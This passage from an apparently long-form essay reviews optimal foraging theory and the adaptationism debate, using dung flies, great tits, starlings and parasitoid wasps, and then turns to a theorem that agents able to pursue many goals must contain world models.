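Multiplying out gives *t*² = *hT*, so the best stay is √(*hT*). With *h* = 4 and *T* = 9, the animal should stay for 6 minutes. If the patches are farther apart and *T* = 25, it should stay for 10.

In the first case, the animal gets 60% of the food in each patch during a 15-minute cycle, or 4% of *G* per minute. As it leaves, it is still finding food at a rate of *Gh*/(*t* + *h*)² = 4*G*/100, which is also 4% of *G* per minute. According to the *marginal value theorem*, which generalizes this result, an animal should leave a patch when its current rate of gain falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, travel time included. If some patches are richer than others, it should leave them all at the same current rate, so it should stay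 longer in the rich ones.

Errors in leaving time reduce intake surprisingly little. An animal that stays for 9 minutes instead of the optimal 6 still gets 96% of the best possible intake, so its regret is small even though it stays 50% too long. Leaving after 3 minutes loses about 11%, so an animal that is unsure of the right time does better to err on the side of staying.

### Dung flies

In the theorem's best-known success, the patch is a female yellow dung fly. Males gather at fresh cow dung, where females come to lay eggs. A male mates with a female and then guards her for about 16 minutes while she lays. The longer he mates, the more of her eggs he fertilizes, because his sperm displace those of earlier males. But each extra minute adds less than the one before, and takes time he could spend finding other females.

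Geoff Parker, who began studying the flies as a student in the 1960s, had no genetic markers to show which male fathered which eggs. In *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications*, Parker (2021) recounts how he irradiated some males with cobalt-60. Their sperm could still fertilize eggs, but the eggs didn't hatch, so he could work out each male's share by counting unhatched eggs. The last male to mate fertilized over 80% of the eggs on average. By interrupting matings, Parker could also measure how a male's share grew with the length of the mating, and field observations gave the average time a male spends searching and guarding.

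With these inputs, the marginal value theorem predicts that mating will last 42 minutes. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reports that it lasts about 36. The match is impressive because Parker measured the inputs separately rather than adjusting them to fit the answer. The remaining error may hardly matter to the flies. In the patch example above, leaving 14% too early reduces intake by only about 0.6%, and if the flies' curve is similarly flat near its peak, selection against the error would be weak.

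The model also predicts how mating time varies between flies. Small males transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find and keep a female, so they should mate for longer, and they do. Males should also mate for longer with larger females, which carry more eggs, and the measured increase matches the prediction.

### Great tits at a moving belt

A second classic model is about which food to accept. Suppose a profitable prey item is worth 8 units of energy and takes 4 seconds to eat, while an unprofitable one is worth 3 units and takes 3 seconds. If a bird finds a profitable item after every 4 seconds of searching, and eats nothing else, it gains 8 units every 8 seconds, or 1 unit per second. Eating an unprofitable item also yields 1 unit per second, so accepting one doesn't change the bird's rate. If profitable items are more common, stopping for an unprofitable one lowers the rate, and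 if they are rarer, the bird should eat everything it meets.

This comparison doesn't include the number of unprofitable items, so the model predicts that a bird with enough good prey will ignore the bad prey no matter how much of it goes by. It also predicts a sudden switch from eating everything to eating only the best prey.

In *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977) offered five captive birds two kinds of prey, both made from mealworms, on a moving belt. When all prey were scarce, the birds took both kinds. When profitable prey came often enough, the birds passed over the unprofitable kind, however common it was, so they were not simply eating whatever was most abundant.

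But the birds changed over gradually. Krebs and colleagues suggested that they spent some time sampling what was available. Errors near the switching point also make little difference, since both choices yield nearly the same return there, so selection would do little to make the switch sharper. *Optimal prey choice and discrimination time in the great tit* (Houston, Krebs and Erichsen, 1980), a follow-up with five great tits, tested a model that included the time a bird needs to tell one kind of prey from the other.

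### The record across many species

Textbooks favor the successes. In 2001 Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed 134 studies of diet choice and found that the theory generally did well when the food stayed still, as seeds, leaves, nectar and clams do. It often failed for predators of moving prey. They attributed much of this failure to the prey. The diet of such a predator depends heavily on which animals it meets and catches, but the simple model treats diet as a matter of choice.

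The record on when animals leave patches is worse. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, compiled the studies that had tested the theorem's numerical predictions:

| Behavior compared with the prediction | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Matched it | 3 |
| Mostly stayed too long | 19 |
| Mostly left too early | 2 |
| Erred in both directions about equally | 2 |
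| Did not fit, but the direction was unclear | 7 |

In 23 of the 26 studies with a clear result, the animals did not behave as predicted. The dung flies are one of two cases in which animals left too early. Some misses were small, such as that of ruddy ducks, which came close to the predicted times, but bluegill sunfish stayed between 4% and 157% too long on average. Qualitative predictions have done better. Many studies have found that animals prefer richer patches and stay in them longer, though there are exceptions, such as tree sparrows that spent the same average time in patches of five different qualities.

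Random mistakes should fall on both sides of the prediction, so Nonacs concluded that the theorem leaves out something important, and suggested predators and the animal's own condition. In his simulation, some patches contain a predator lying in wait. The longer a forager survives in a patch, the more likely the patch is safe, and moving on brings a new risk. Nonacs calculated the best action for every combination of energy reserves, remaining food and danger, and compared it with the theorem's rule in simulated populations of 20,000 foragers.

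| Conditions | Survival | Raising young | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden predators, with risk falling the longer the forager stays | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| Constant risk everywhere, with no extra risk from travel | 98% | 99% | 91% |

The figures give the success of foragers that follow the marginal value theorem as a percentage of the best possible. These foragers do almost as well as possible when the theorem's assumptions nearly hold, but can do disastrously when the assumptions fail. The better strategy is then to stay longer in each patch, as the real animals do.

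This would explain the direction of the errors, but 15 of the 19 studies that found overstaying used captive animals, most of which presumably faced no predators. These animals may have kept habits that help in the wild. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory much harder to refute, because a biologist can then attribute any misfit in captivity to conditions elsewhere. Another possible explanation, which doesn't require predators, is that mistakes in one direction do more harm than mistakes in the other, as in the patch example.

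### Inconsistent choices

An animal that maximizes any single currency should at least choose consistently. If it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it should prefer *A* to *C*, a property called *transitivity*. Offering it an extra option should also never make it choose one of the original options more often, a property economists call *regularity*. Researchers can test both properties without knowing the currency.

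Some foraging animals have inconsistent preferences. In 1994 Sharoni Shafir reported that some honeybees had circular preferences among artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. In 2001 Thomas Waite offered gray jays raisins inside tubes. The jays preferred one raisin near the entrance to two farther in, and two to three farther in still, but they did not prefer the one raisin to the three. In 2002 Shafir, Waite and Brian Smith found that adding an inferior third option changed both species' preferences between the first two. This suggests that the animals compare options with one another rather than giving each a fixed value.

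In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) report a simpler explanation for such an effect in starlings. An experimenter can tell a person what the options are but has to train an animal by letting it try them, and the options it tries may affect how hungry it is. The starlings chose between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter wait. Training also included an inferior third option, or decoy. Each bird did the experiment twice, with a different decoy each time, and one decoy provided more food overall than the other.

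When the decoy provided less food, the birds tended to favor the larger meal more strongly (p = 0.06). But extra food without a decoy produced the same kind of difference (p = 0.008), and when the experimenters used extra food to offset the difference between the decoys, the effect disappeared (p = 0.68). Each of the two decoy experiments used only six birds, so the disappearance is weak evidence by itself. Together, the three results make a good case that hunger explains the effect, at least in these starlings.

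John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston went further in 2014, arguing that natural selection can favor choices that look inconsistent even when the animal's condition stays the same. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains that foods take different amounts of time to handle, so the choice between two of them depends on what else the animal could do with that time.

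A predator that always maximizes energy can reverse its choice between two prey when a third option, worse than the one it first chose, is added. Suppose a predator gets 2 units of energy per minute from ordinary hunting. It meets prey *A*, worth 4 units and eaten in one minute, and prey *B*, worth 12 units and eaten in four. Each will escape unless attacked at once, so the predator can catch only one. Over four minutes, *A* followed by ordinary hunting yields 4 + 6 = 10 units and *B* yields 12, so it should take *B*. If there is also a slower animal, *C*, worth 9 units and eaten in three minutes, *C* followed by hunting yields 11 units, which is still less than *B*. But *C* will stay within reach for one more minute, so the predator can eat *A* and then *C* for 13 units, and it should now start with *A*.

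This complicates any use of the coherence theorems on animals. Those theorems concern choices among complete outcomes. The predator's choices are consistent if the outcomes are everything it eats in four minutes, and look irrational only if the outcomes are taken to be *A* and *B*. But an observer who can redescribe the outcomes freely can make almost any behavior consistent, so the test rules out almost nothing.

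In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) give a similar interpretation of a mistake that clearly reduced the animals' rewards. Their starlings chose between two options that gave a reward with different probabilities after a delay. The birds strongly preferred the less likely reward if they got an immediate signal of whether it was coming, although they couldn't use the information. This preference disappeared when the signal came just before the outcome. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that early information is usually valuable in nature, because a predator that can tell its prey will escape can abandon the chase. They conclude that the mistake supports the optimality approach. The effect of timing fits their account well, but a theory that gains support from both optimal and suboptimal behavior should be treated with caution.

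The cause of inconsistent choices is known in more detail in roundworms. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces violations of both transitivity and regularity to single sensory neurons, in which one option alters the response to another. This explanation doesn't require the inconsistency to be useful.

Other animals choose consistently. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports that male fruit flies rank females from different genetic lines in a single order, and that their choices help them produce more offspring. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* (Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues, 2013) reports that 90% of 40 female fish chose transitively among males of different sizes. Three choices among three males can come out in eight ways, two of which are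 circular, so a female choosing at random would be transitive 75% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce about 30 consistent females, compared with the 36 observed. The probability of getting 36 or more by chance is about 1.6%, so the fish probably do have real preferences, but the evidence is weaker than the 90% figure suggests.

### The dispute over adaptationism

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining traits as optimal adaptations. They compared such traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces below its domes. A dome resting on round arches always leaves such spaces, though the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the mosaics. A trait may likewise be a by-product of how an organism grows, or it may result from chance.

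Gould and Lewontin's complaint about method is more relevant to foraging. They thought biologists divided an organism into separate traits and invented a story about the usefulness of each. In their account, biologists replaced any story that evidence refuted with another, and described any trait that was plainly not optimal as part of an optimal compromise. They objected that this method let no observation count against optimality.

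Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith (1990) replied in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* that optimality models are meant to test a biologist's understanding of the constraints and selection pressures behind a particular trait, not to show that natural selection produces optimal solutions. If a model fails, the biologist has misunderstood something and should find out what. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) likewise argues for decoupling the models from adaptationism, roughly the view that selection is by far the most important cause of traits.

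This is a good defense of the models as a way of doing biology, and the dung fly work shows how much the method can reveal. But it doesn't support the argument from optimality, because researchers who assume optimality in order to discover constraints can't also use their results as evidence that selection optimizes.

Orzack and Sober (1994) proposed a way to get that evidence in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*. They first separate three claims that biologists tend to conflate: that selection played some role in a trait's evolution, that it was an important cause, and that it was the only cause that matters. Only the third implies that the trait is optimal, meaning as good as the local alternatives allow. For instance, if the fittest animals are those with two different versions of a gene, some of their offspring will always inherit two copies of the same version. Selection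 is then very important, but it can't make the whole population optimal.

Their test of optimality has two parts. The model's numbers must fit the data by ordinary statistical standards, since getting the direction right shows only that selection was important. All individuals must also fit the model equally well. Suppose a model predicts that each wasp will dig 60% of its nests and take over other wasps' burrows the rest of the time. If 60% of the wasps always dig and 40% never do, the population matches the predicted average exactly, but no individual wasp behaves as predicted.

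Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets with the data and analyses needed to apply both parts of the test. One concerns the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*, whose females face this choice about nests. In New Hampshire, the population's mix of behaviors matched the model and individuals did not differ significantly from one another. The model failed in Michigan. The New Hampshire result is also a little uncertain, because a female makes only about a dozen such decisions in her life, and Orzack and Sober warn that too few observations make individuals look more alike than they are. The other set, on sex ratios in a parasitic wasp, supports the claim that selection was important but not the claim of optimality.

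They thought 40 or 50 suitable studies might be enough to test adaptationism, and that it would be vindicated if 45 out of 50 passed. Few biologists took up the plan. *Optimality Explanations*, a later philosophical paper, says that few if any evolutionary biologists use optimality models to test adaptationism.

### Revising a model after it fails

Scientists in every field revise models that fail, often improving them, but a fit found after several attempts is weaker evidence that a behavior is optimal than a fit on the first attempt. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of fitting if the behavior is optimal and a 20% chance if it isn't. A fit on the first attempt then favors optimality by 4.5 to 1. If researchers instead try up to five independent models, with different currencies or constraints, and stop at the first one that fits, they have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of finding a fit even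 when the behavior isn't optimal. They are almost certain to find one when it is, so their success favors optimality by only about 1.5 to 1.

When a model fails in a consistent pattern, the pattern can be a good clue to what is missing. In *Evolution of Host Selection and Clutch Size in Parasitoid Wasps*, Charnov and Skinner describe a model of how many eggs a wasp should lay that failed "in a very particular way", which led them to add factors they had left out. But the evidence remains weaker until someone checks the new factors separately. Orzack and Sober ask for an independent reason to accept any new constraint, and for the revised model to account for differences between individuals as well as the average.

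The dung fly research meets the first of these demands. An early model of male size predicted that very small males would mate for much longer than they do. It assumed that a male's sperm directly push out those already in the female's storage organs. Simmons and colleagues report that studies of the females' tissues and of isotope-labeled sperm later showed that the sperm first enter another chamber, and movements of the female's ducts then carry them into storage. A model based on this process fits males of all sizes. The evidence for this new constraint did not come from the mating times the researchers wanted to explain.

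Nonacs's simulation shows that danger from predators could make animals stay longer than the theorem predicts, but that doesn't yet establish that it did so in the 19 studies. To show that, someone would have to measure the danger each population faced and use it to predict how much that population overstayed.

The same requirement applies to a forecast about a system nobody has built yet. The premise that selection yields near-optimal behavior predicts what the system will do only if the forecaster knows the currency and the constraints beforehand, rather than filling them in after seeing the result. In training, engineers specify the currency, but they still have to discover the constraints, such as which solutions gradient descent can reach and how much computation each one needs.

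## Wasps that do well by simple rules

The argument from optimality also assumes that near-optimal behavior across many situations requires agent-like structure. The rival explanation is that the animal follows a rule of thumb, a simple rule that gives good results in its usual environment without computing the best action. Parasitoid wasps are useful for comparing the two explanations. A female lays her eggs in or on another insect, and her larvae eat it. Finding hosts leads directly to offspring, so biologists can measure her success better than that of a foraging bird. For several species, they also know something about the rules behind the behavior.

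### How many sons to lay

Most animals produce roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters. In 1967 William Hamilton explained why some wasps produce mostly daughters. In these species the young mate where they hatched, and only the females fly away. If a single mother laid all the eggs, her sons compete only with each other for mates, which Hamilton called *local mate competition*, so extra sons are a waste. A lone mother with 100 eggs who has 50 sons sends out 50 mated daughters. If 10 sons are enough to mate with all their sisters, she can send out 90, which is 80% more.

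When several mothers share a patch, a son can also mate with other mothers' daughters, so sons are worth more. Suppose *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs. One of them makes a fraction *r* of hers sons, and the others use a fraction *s*. Her success is proportional to her daughters plus her sons' matings:

*w* = (1 − *r*) + *r* × [(1 − *r*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)] / [*r* + (*n* − 1)*s*].

The predicted fraction is the one that no mother can improve on when all the others use it. Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero, and then setting *s* equal to *r*, gives

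*r* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*.

This is 0.25 for two mothers and 0.4 for five, and it approaches one half as the number grows. For one mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

Wasps can control the sex of their young because fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons. With this kind of inheritance, inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons. This multiplies the best fraction of sons by (1 + *F*)/(1 + 2*F*), where *F* measures inbreeding. With two mothers and *F* = 0.2, the fraction falls from 0.25 to about 0.21.

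*Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs on fly pupae. According to *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, the males can't fly and stay near where they emerged, competing for females. Mothers lay about 10% sons when alone on a patch and a larger fraction when they share it. *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation* (2004) confirms that mothers behave as the theory predicts, but finds that they respond mainly to eggs other females have laid and less to the females themselves.

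The same seems to be true in the wild. In *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues used genetic markers to work out which female had laid which eggs. A mother's fraction of sons on a host depended on how many eggs she had laid there compared with other females. Neither the number of mothers on the whole patch nor their relatedness had a direct effect. Relative egg numbers are a good cue because they largely determine how much a mother's sons will compete with their own brothers.

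Nobody knows how the wasp's brain turns this cue into a sex ratio. *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation* compared gene activity in the heads of females that had laid eggs with different numbers of rivals, and found no differences associated with the response. So although *Nasonia* is good evidence that a wasp can behave nearly optimally, we can infer little from it about the mechanism that produces this behavior.

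### Sons first, daughters last

The mechanism is clearer in the wasps that pollinate figs. One or more females crawl into a fig and lay their eggs in its flowers, and their offspring mate inside it. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* reports that sons typically make up about 10% of the offspring with one mother, 25% with two and 40% with four. Hamilton's basic formula gives 25% for two and 37.5% for four.

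A mother may not need to count her rivals to achieve this. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) killed females of five species after an hour of laying. Between 66% and 70% of their offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% for females that died naturally. The females lay mostly sons first and mostly daughters afterward. If several share a fig and run out of room, they would lay fewer daughters, and the proportion of sons would rise.

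Suppose a fig has room for 180 eggs, and every mother lays 20 sons and then daughters until the fig is full. If the mothers share the space equally, the rule gives these results:

| Mothers in the fig | Eggs per mother | Sons under the rule | Sons under Hamilton's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 11% | Just enough |
| 2 | 90 | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | 60 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 45 | 44% | 38% |
| 5 | 36 | 56% | 40% |

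The rule comes close to the formula in small groups, although no mother counts the others or predicts how her sons will fare. It fails in large groups, where more than half the offspring are sons. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) reports that real fig wasps also produce too many sons when unnaturally many mothers share a fig. *The mechanism of sex ratio adjustment in a pollinating fig wasp* (Raja, Suleman and colleagues, 2008) found that in one species extra females changed the sex ratio only when space was short.

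The wasps fit the theory less closely than is commonly believed. Greeff and Kjellberg compared data on 25 species with a version of the formula that allows for inbreeding. The fraction of sons nearly always rose with the number of mothers, but on average it was lower than predicted, by 1.5 percentage points with two mothers and 4.3 with three. No species both met the formula's assumptions and matched its predictions.

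But small errors do little harm. In one calculated example, each of two mothers lays 210 eggs and the best number of sons is 45. Any number from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the best possible success. Having any bias toward daughters matters much more. If the rest of the population lays half sons, a lone mother gains 80% by laying 10% sons, and the cruder rule of laying 21% sons in every fig still gains her 57%, which is most of that benefit.

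### A response to the wrong species

In about half of the species studied, mothers also lay extra sons when another female is present. Greeff, Mnguni and Warren (2025), in *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes*, tested whether this response depends on the competition the sons will actually face. They put females of the fig wasp *Ceratosolen arabicus* into figs either alone or half an hour after a female of a related species, *C. galili*. The two species don't interbreed, so a lone *C. arabicus* mother should lay few sons in both cases. But the fraction of sons rose from 10% to 25% when *C. galili* was present. The wrong sex ratio reduced the mothers' success by an estimated 12%, in addition to a 27% loss from less room for eggs.

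The proportion of sons rose partly because mothers laid fewer daughters in a crowded fig, but they also laid more sons. Pentz (2020) found that *C. galili* mothers adjust their sex ratio when another female of their species is present, even when there is room for all their eggs. So some fig wasps sense other females, but at least in *C. arabicus* the response doesn't reliably depend on whether the different mothers' sons will be rivals.

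The experiment involved only 20 clutches, and on its own it can't rule out planning. A fig wasp often loses part of her antennae as she squeezes into the fig, so she may be unable to tell the species apart. A planner with the same poor information could make the same mistake.

### When to leave a patch

*Venturia canescens*, which older papers call *Nemeritis canescens*, lays its eggs in moth caterpillars hidden in stored food or fruit. Hubbard and Cook, in *Optimal foraging by parasitoid wasps*, watched wasps search patches with different numbers of hosts and found encouraging agreement between the wasps' behaviour and an optimality model. The marginal value theorem predicts when a wasp should leave a patch, and Waage (1977), in *Behavioural Aspects of Foraging in the Parasitoid Nemeritis canescens*, investigated how the wasp decides to leave.

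Caterpillars leave a secretion where they feed, and its scent makes the wasp walk about and probe for hosts. When she reaches the edge of the scented area, she turns back. This response weakens with time until she no longer turns back, and she leaves the patch. A stronger scent, which usually means more caterpillars, makes her stay longer, and so does laying an egg. Waage published a model of this process in 1979.

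In a simplified version, the wasp's tendency to stay starts at 10 and falls by 1 every minute. Each egg she lays adds 4, and she leaves when the tendency reaches zero.

| Minute | Event | Tendency to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She enters the patch | 10 |
| 4 | She lays an egg | 6, rising to 10 |
| 7 | She lays an egg | 7, rising to 11 |
| 13 | She lays an egg | 5, rising to 9 |
| 22 | She leaves | 0 |

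The wasp would have left an empty patch with the same scent after 10 minutes. She stays longer in the patch with hosts, as she should, but she never calculates her rate of success or compares it with the rate elsewhere in the habitat.

The rule works well when some patches hold many hosts and others few, because finding one host is then a sign that there are more. It works badly when all patches are alike. If every patch holds three hosts, the wasp in the table wastes nine minutes after laying her third egg. With five minutes of travel between patches, she lays 3 eggs every 27 minutes. A wasp that left right after her third egg would lay 3 every 18 minutes, a 50% higher rate. But in a varied habitat, a wasp that always stayed until her third egg and then left would get stuck in patches with only two hosts, and would leave nine hosts unused in a patch of twelve.

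*Time allocation strategies in insect parasitoids* (Wajnberg, 2006) reviews three even simpler rules: leave a patch after finding a fixed number of hosts, after a fixed time, or after a fixed time without finding a host. In 1981, Yoh Iwasa and colleagues showed that the best of these depends on how the hosts are distributed. The first rule works best when patches are nearly alike, the second when hosts are scattered at random, and the third when hosts are strongly clumped.

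Real wasps use different rules too. *The effect of temperature on host patch exploitation by an egg parasitoid* found that *Anaphes listronoti* females become more likely to leave after each egg, which suits patches of similar quality. *V. canescens* is a puzzle because Waage's rule should do poorly with its outdoor hosts, which are sparse and evenly spread according to *Adaptations to different habitats in sexual and asexual populations of parasitoid wasps*. In 1995 Gerard Driessen and colleagues reported that laying an egg made *V. canescens* females more likely to leave, the opposite of Waage's result. Populations may have evolved different rules, or the wasps may switch between them.

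The evidence that parasitoids behave optimally is mostly qualitative. Wajnberg's review found that nearly all the species tested stay longer where there are more hosts. Only two studies had tested whether wasps leave good and bad patches at the same rate of success, as the theorem requires, and this held for one species but not the other.

In Waage's model, the tendency to stay affects only whether the wasp turns back at the edge. Someone could call it an estimate of how many hosts remain, since in a varied habitat it rises and falls with that number, but it doesn't represent what would follow from leaving or from any other action. The wasp also doesn't seem to need a representation of a host. *Cognitive adaptation in asexual and sexual wasps living in contrasted environments* mentions an informal observation that *V. canescens* doesn't try to lay eggs once the scented food is gone, even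 with caterpillars in front of it.

### Fights over a burrow

Digger wasps stock burrows with paralyzed insects for their young to eat. A female *Sphex ichneumoneus* sometimes moves into a burrow that another female is still using, and both bring katydids until they meet and fight. The winner keeps everything in the burrow. If one wasp has brought four katydids and the other has brought one, each stands to win all five, so it seems both should be willing to fight equally hard.

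Richard Dawkins and Jane Brockmann found in 1980 that how long a wasp fought depended on how many katydids she had brought herself. *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy* (Fagerström, 1982) describes the result as a tendency for the female who has invested least to give up. Biologists compared this to the British government's spending on the Concorde airliner, which seemed to continue because so much money had already gone into it. According to Coleman and Gross (1991), Dawkins and Brockmann were among those who introduced the phrase "commit the Concorde fallacy" for such behavior in animals.

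Dawkins and Brockmann suggested that a wasp may be unable to take account of the prey her rival brought. The amount she brought herself would then be a reasonable guide to the burrow's value, because a burrow she has stocked heavily usually holds a lot of food.

Sargent and Gross, in *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy*, give a reason to doubt that a wasp is making a mistake when she fights harder for a burrow she has put more into. If reproducing now reduces her ability to reproduce later, a wasp that has put more into this burrow may have less left for future ones, so she should fight harder to keep it. Past investment and future benefit are then hard to separate. An experimenter could separate them by secretly adding katydids to the burrow. A wasp that went by the burrow's contents should then fight longer, if she could detect the added katydids, but one that went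 by her own past effort should not.

### The Sphex routine

The most famous story about a wasp following a simple rule is also about *Sphex*. A female brings a paralyzed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and drags it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the usual version, she never learns to pull it straight in, even after forty repetitions. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behavior that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and Daniel Dennett used the story for decades to discuss minds and free will.

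*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who described the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also wrote that wasps of the same species in another colony soon stopped repeating the routine. The anecdote reached philosophers through a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, which left out the second colony. Wooldridge's probable source had reported, in the same paragraph as the anecdote, that George and Elizabeth Peckham got a different result with an American *Sphex*. Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann later tried the test too.

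| Experimenter | Wasps | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | Colonies of one *Sphex* species | One wasp repeated the routine 40 times, but those in another colony stopped after a few trials |
| The Peckhams | One *Sphex* female | Broke the routine after 4, 4 and 7 repetitions on different days |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Repeated it up to 20 times, then broke it |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Repeated it no more than 3 or 4 times |
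| Brockmann | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* females | 12 repeated it all 15 times, 10 broke it, 5 gave up searching, and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The visit inside can also be useful. Brockmann thought it helped because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backward, and Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn around. Keijzer concludes that the popular story gives a misleadingly one-sided picture of wasps.

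The correction is fair, but variable behavior isn't evidence of planning. If the wasp's tendency to go inside weakened with each repetition, the loop would eventually end, much as *V. canescens* leaves a patch when its response to the edge fades.

Baerends's other work is better evidence of these wasps' abilities. An *A. adriaansei* female looks after more than one nest at a time. She visits a nest without carrying prey, and how many caterpillars she brings afterward depends on what she found there. Baerends changed the contents of artificial nests and showed that this effect could last into the next day. The wasp must store information about her nests, which is more than a chain of reflexes requires. But she could use that information by following a fixed rule, such as bringing more caterpillars to a nest that was low on food, without predicting what will happen to the larva.

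### Selection acts on the rule

Biologists who use optimality models usually ignore such mechanisms, assuming that an animal's psychology, such as the way it learns, doesn't prevent it from behaving optimally. In *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) named this assumption the *behavioral gambit*. They argue that it is sometimes wrong, and that biologists should treat the mechanisms as the target of selection instead of the behavior they produce.

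John McNamara and Alasdair Houston made a related argument in 2009. Natural environments are too complicated for an animal to have a separate best response to every situation, so selection favors rules that do well on average across all the situations the animal meets. If situation *i* occurs with probability *pᵢ* and a rule brings success *wᵢ* in it, selection favors the rule with the highest

*W* = Σ *pᵢwᵢ*.

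The best rule can do badly in some situations if they are rare or if it does well enough elsewhere. Greeff and colleagues explain their fig wasps' mistake this way. About 15% of the figs with *C. arabicus* mothers also held *C. galili*, so a 12% loss in those figs averages out to about 1.8% across all figs with *C. arabicus* mothers. But 47% of *C. arabicus* females shared a fig only with others of their own species. In Hamilton's basic model, a mother who lays 10% sons when her one rival lays 25% does about 9% worse than if she matched the rival. Avoiding that loss in 47% of cases gains about 4% on average. This is a rough calculation, partly because crowding would raise the fraction of sons anyway, but it shows how selection could maintain a response that is wrong in about 15% of figs.

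If selection works on rules in this way, an animal's success in its usual environment is poor evidence that it represents a goal. The devaluation test in rats was informative because it changed the value of the food without changing anything else in the box. The equivalent for a wasp is to separate the cue from what it normally indicates, as Greeff and colleagues did with the second species.

### Do varied environments make simple rules inadequate?

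Defenders of the argument from optimality can reply that simple rules work only in simple environments, and that selection would have to produce a planner if the environment were varied enough. The patch-leaving rules partly support this reply, since a rule that works well when hosts are clumped does badly when they are evenly spread.

But an animal can often cope with variety by adjusting a rule. Wajnberg reports that wasps of several species stay longer in a patch if experimenters have held them captive since the last one, as they should when patches are far apart. Freshly caught females of another species left patches sooner than females reared in the laboratory, probably because the caught females had experienced a richer habitat. A wasp could make both adjustments by letting recent experience raise or lower her initial tendency to stay. Wajnberg also describes computer simulations in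 which foragers that learned patch quality by sampling soon spread out across patches almost as well as foragers that knew every patch from the start, as long as the food didn't run out quickly.

Some simple rules also work in more situations than they seem to. A fig wasp that lays her sons first produces a suitably high fraction of sons when she arrives late, lays few eggs, or loses space to rivals. An optimality model would need a separate calculation for each situation.

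Selection may also leave a harmful failure uncorrected. *C. galili* has shared the same figs with *C. arabicus* for at least 750 generations and probably far longer. Greeff and colleagues think a 12% loss in such a common situation is too large to be due to weak selection. They think the mechanism is too simple for selection to adjust it separately for each kind of neighbor. So variety and strong selection together don't guarantee a better mechanism, though the wasp's broken antennae may limit her more than her lack of a planner does.

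The reply is stronger when the goals vary as well as the environments. A parasitoid wasp meets many different patches, but her task is always the same, so selection can build the right response to each cue into a rule. Such rules wouldn't work for a system that must pursue whatever goal it is given, because the right response to a cue then depends on the goal. The proofs that broad competence requires a world model are about systems of that kind.

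## What an agent that can reach many goals must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any system good enough at pursuing whatever goal someone gives it must contain an accurate model of its environment. Their theorem is the strongest mathematical support so far for the second premise of the argument from optimality, at least for one of the three parts of an agent.

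The theorem is about *goal-conditioned policies*, which are rules that take the history so far and a goal supplied from outside, and return an action. A navigation app works roughly this way, taking the car's movements and a destination and returning the next turn.

### The conditions of the theorem

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state. At least two actions are available. Each action leads from each state to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. For this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of those probabilities with limited error.

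The simplest goal is to reach a certain state immediately, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these simple goals in sequence, and a goal can also offer alternatives. In one example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

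The agent may fall short of the best possible agent by up to a fraction *δ*, called its failure rate. If the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% must reach it at least 72% of the time. The same failure rate applies to every goal up to depth *n*. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned, and they don't require it to have the consistent preferences that coherence theorems do.

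### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof relies on the agent's first move when it must choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. The robot is told to either raise its left arm and then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most *k* times, or raise its right arm and then push it ten times, with the door opening more than *k* times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its best option is to raise the arm that goes with the likelier result.

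| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
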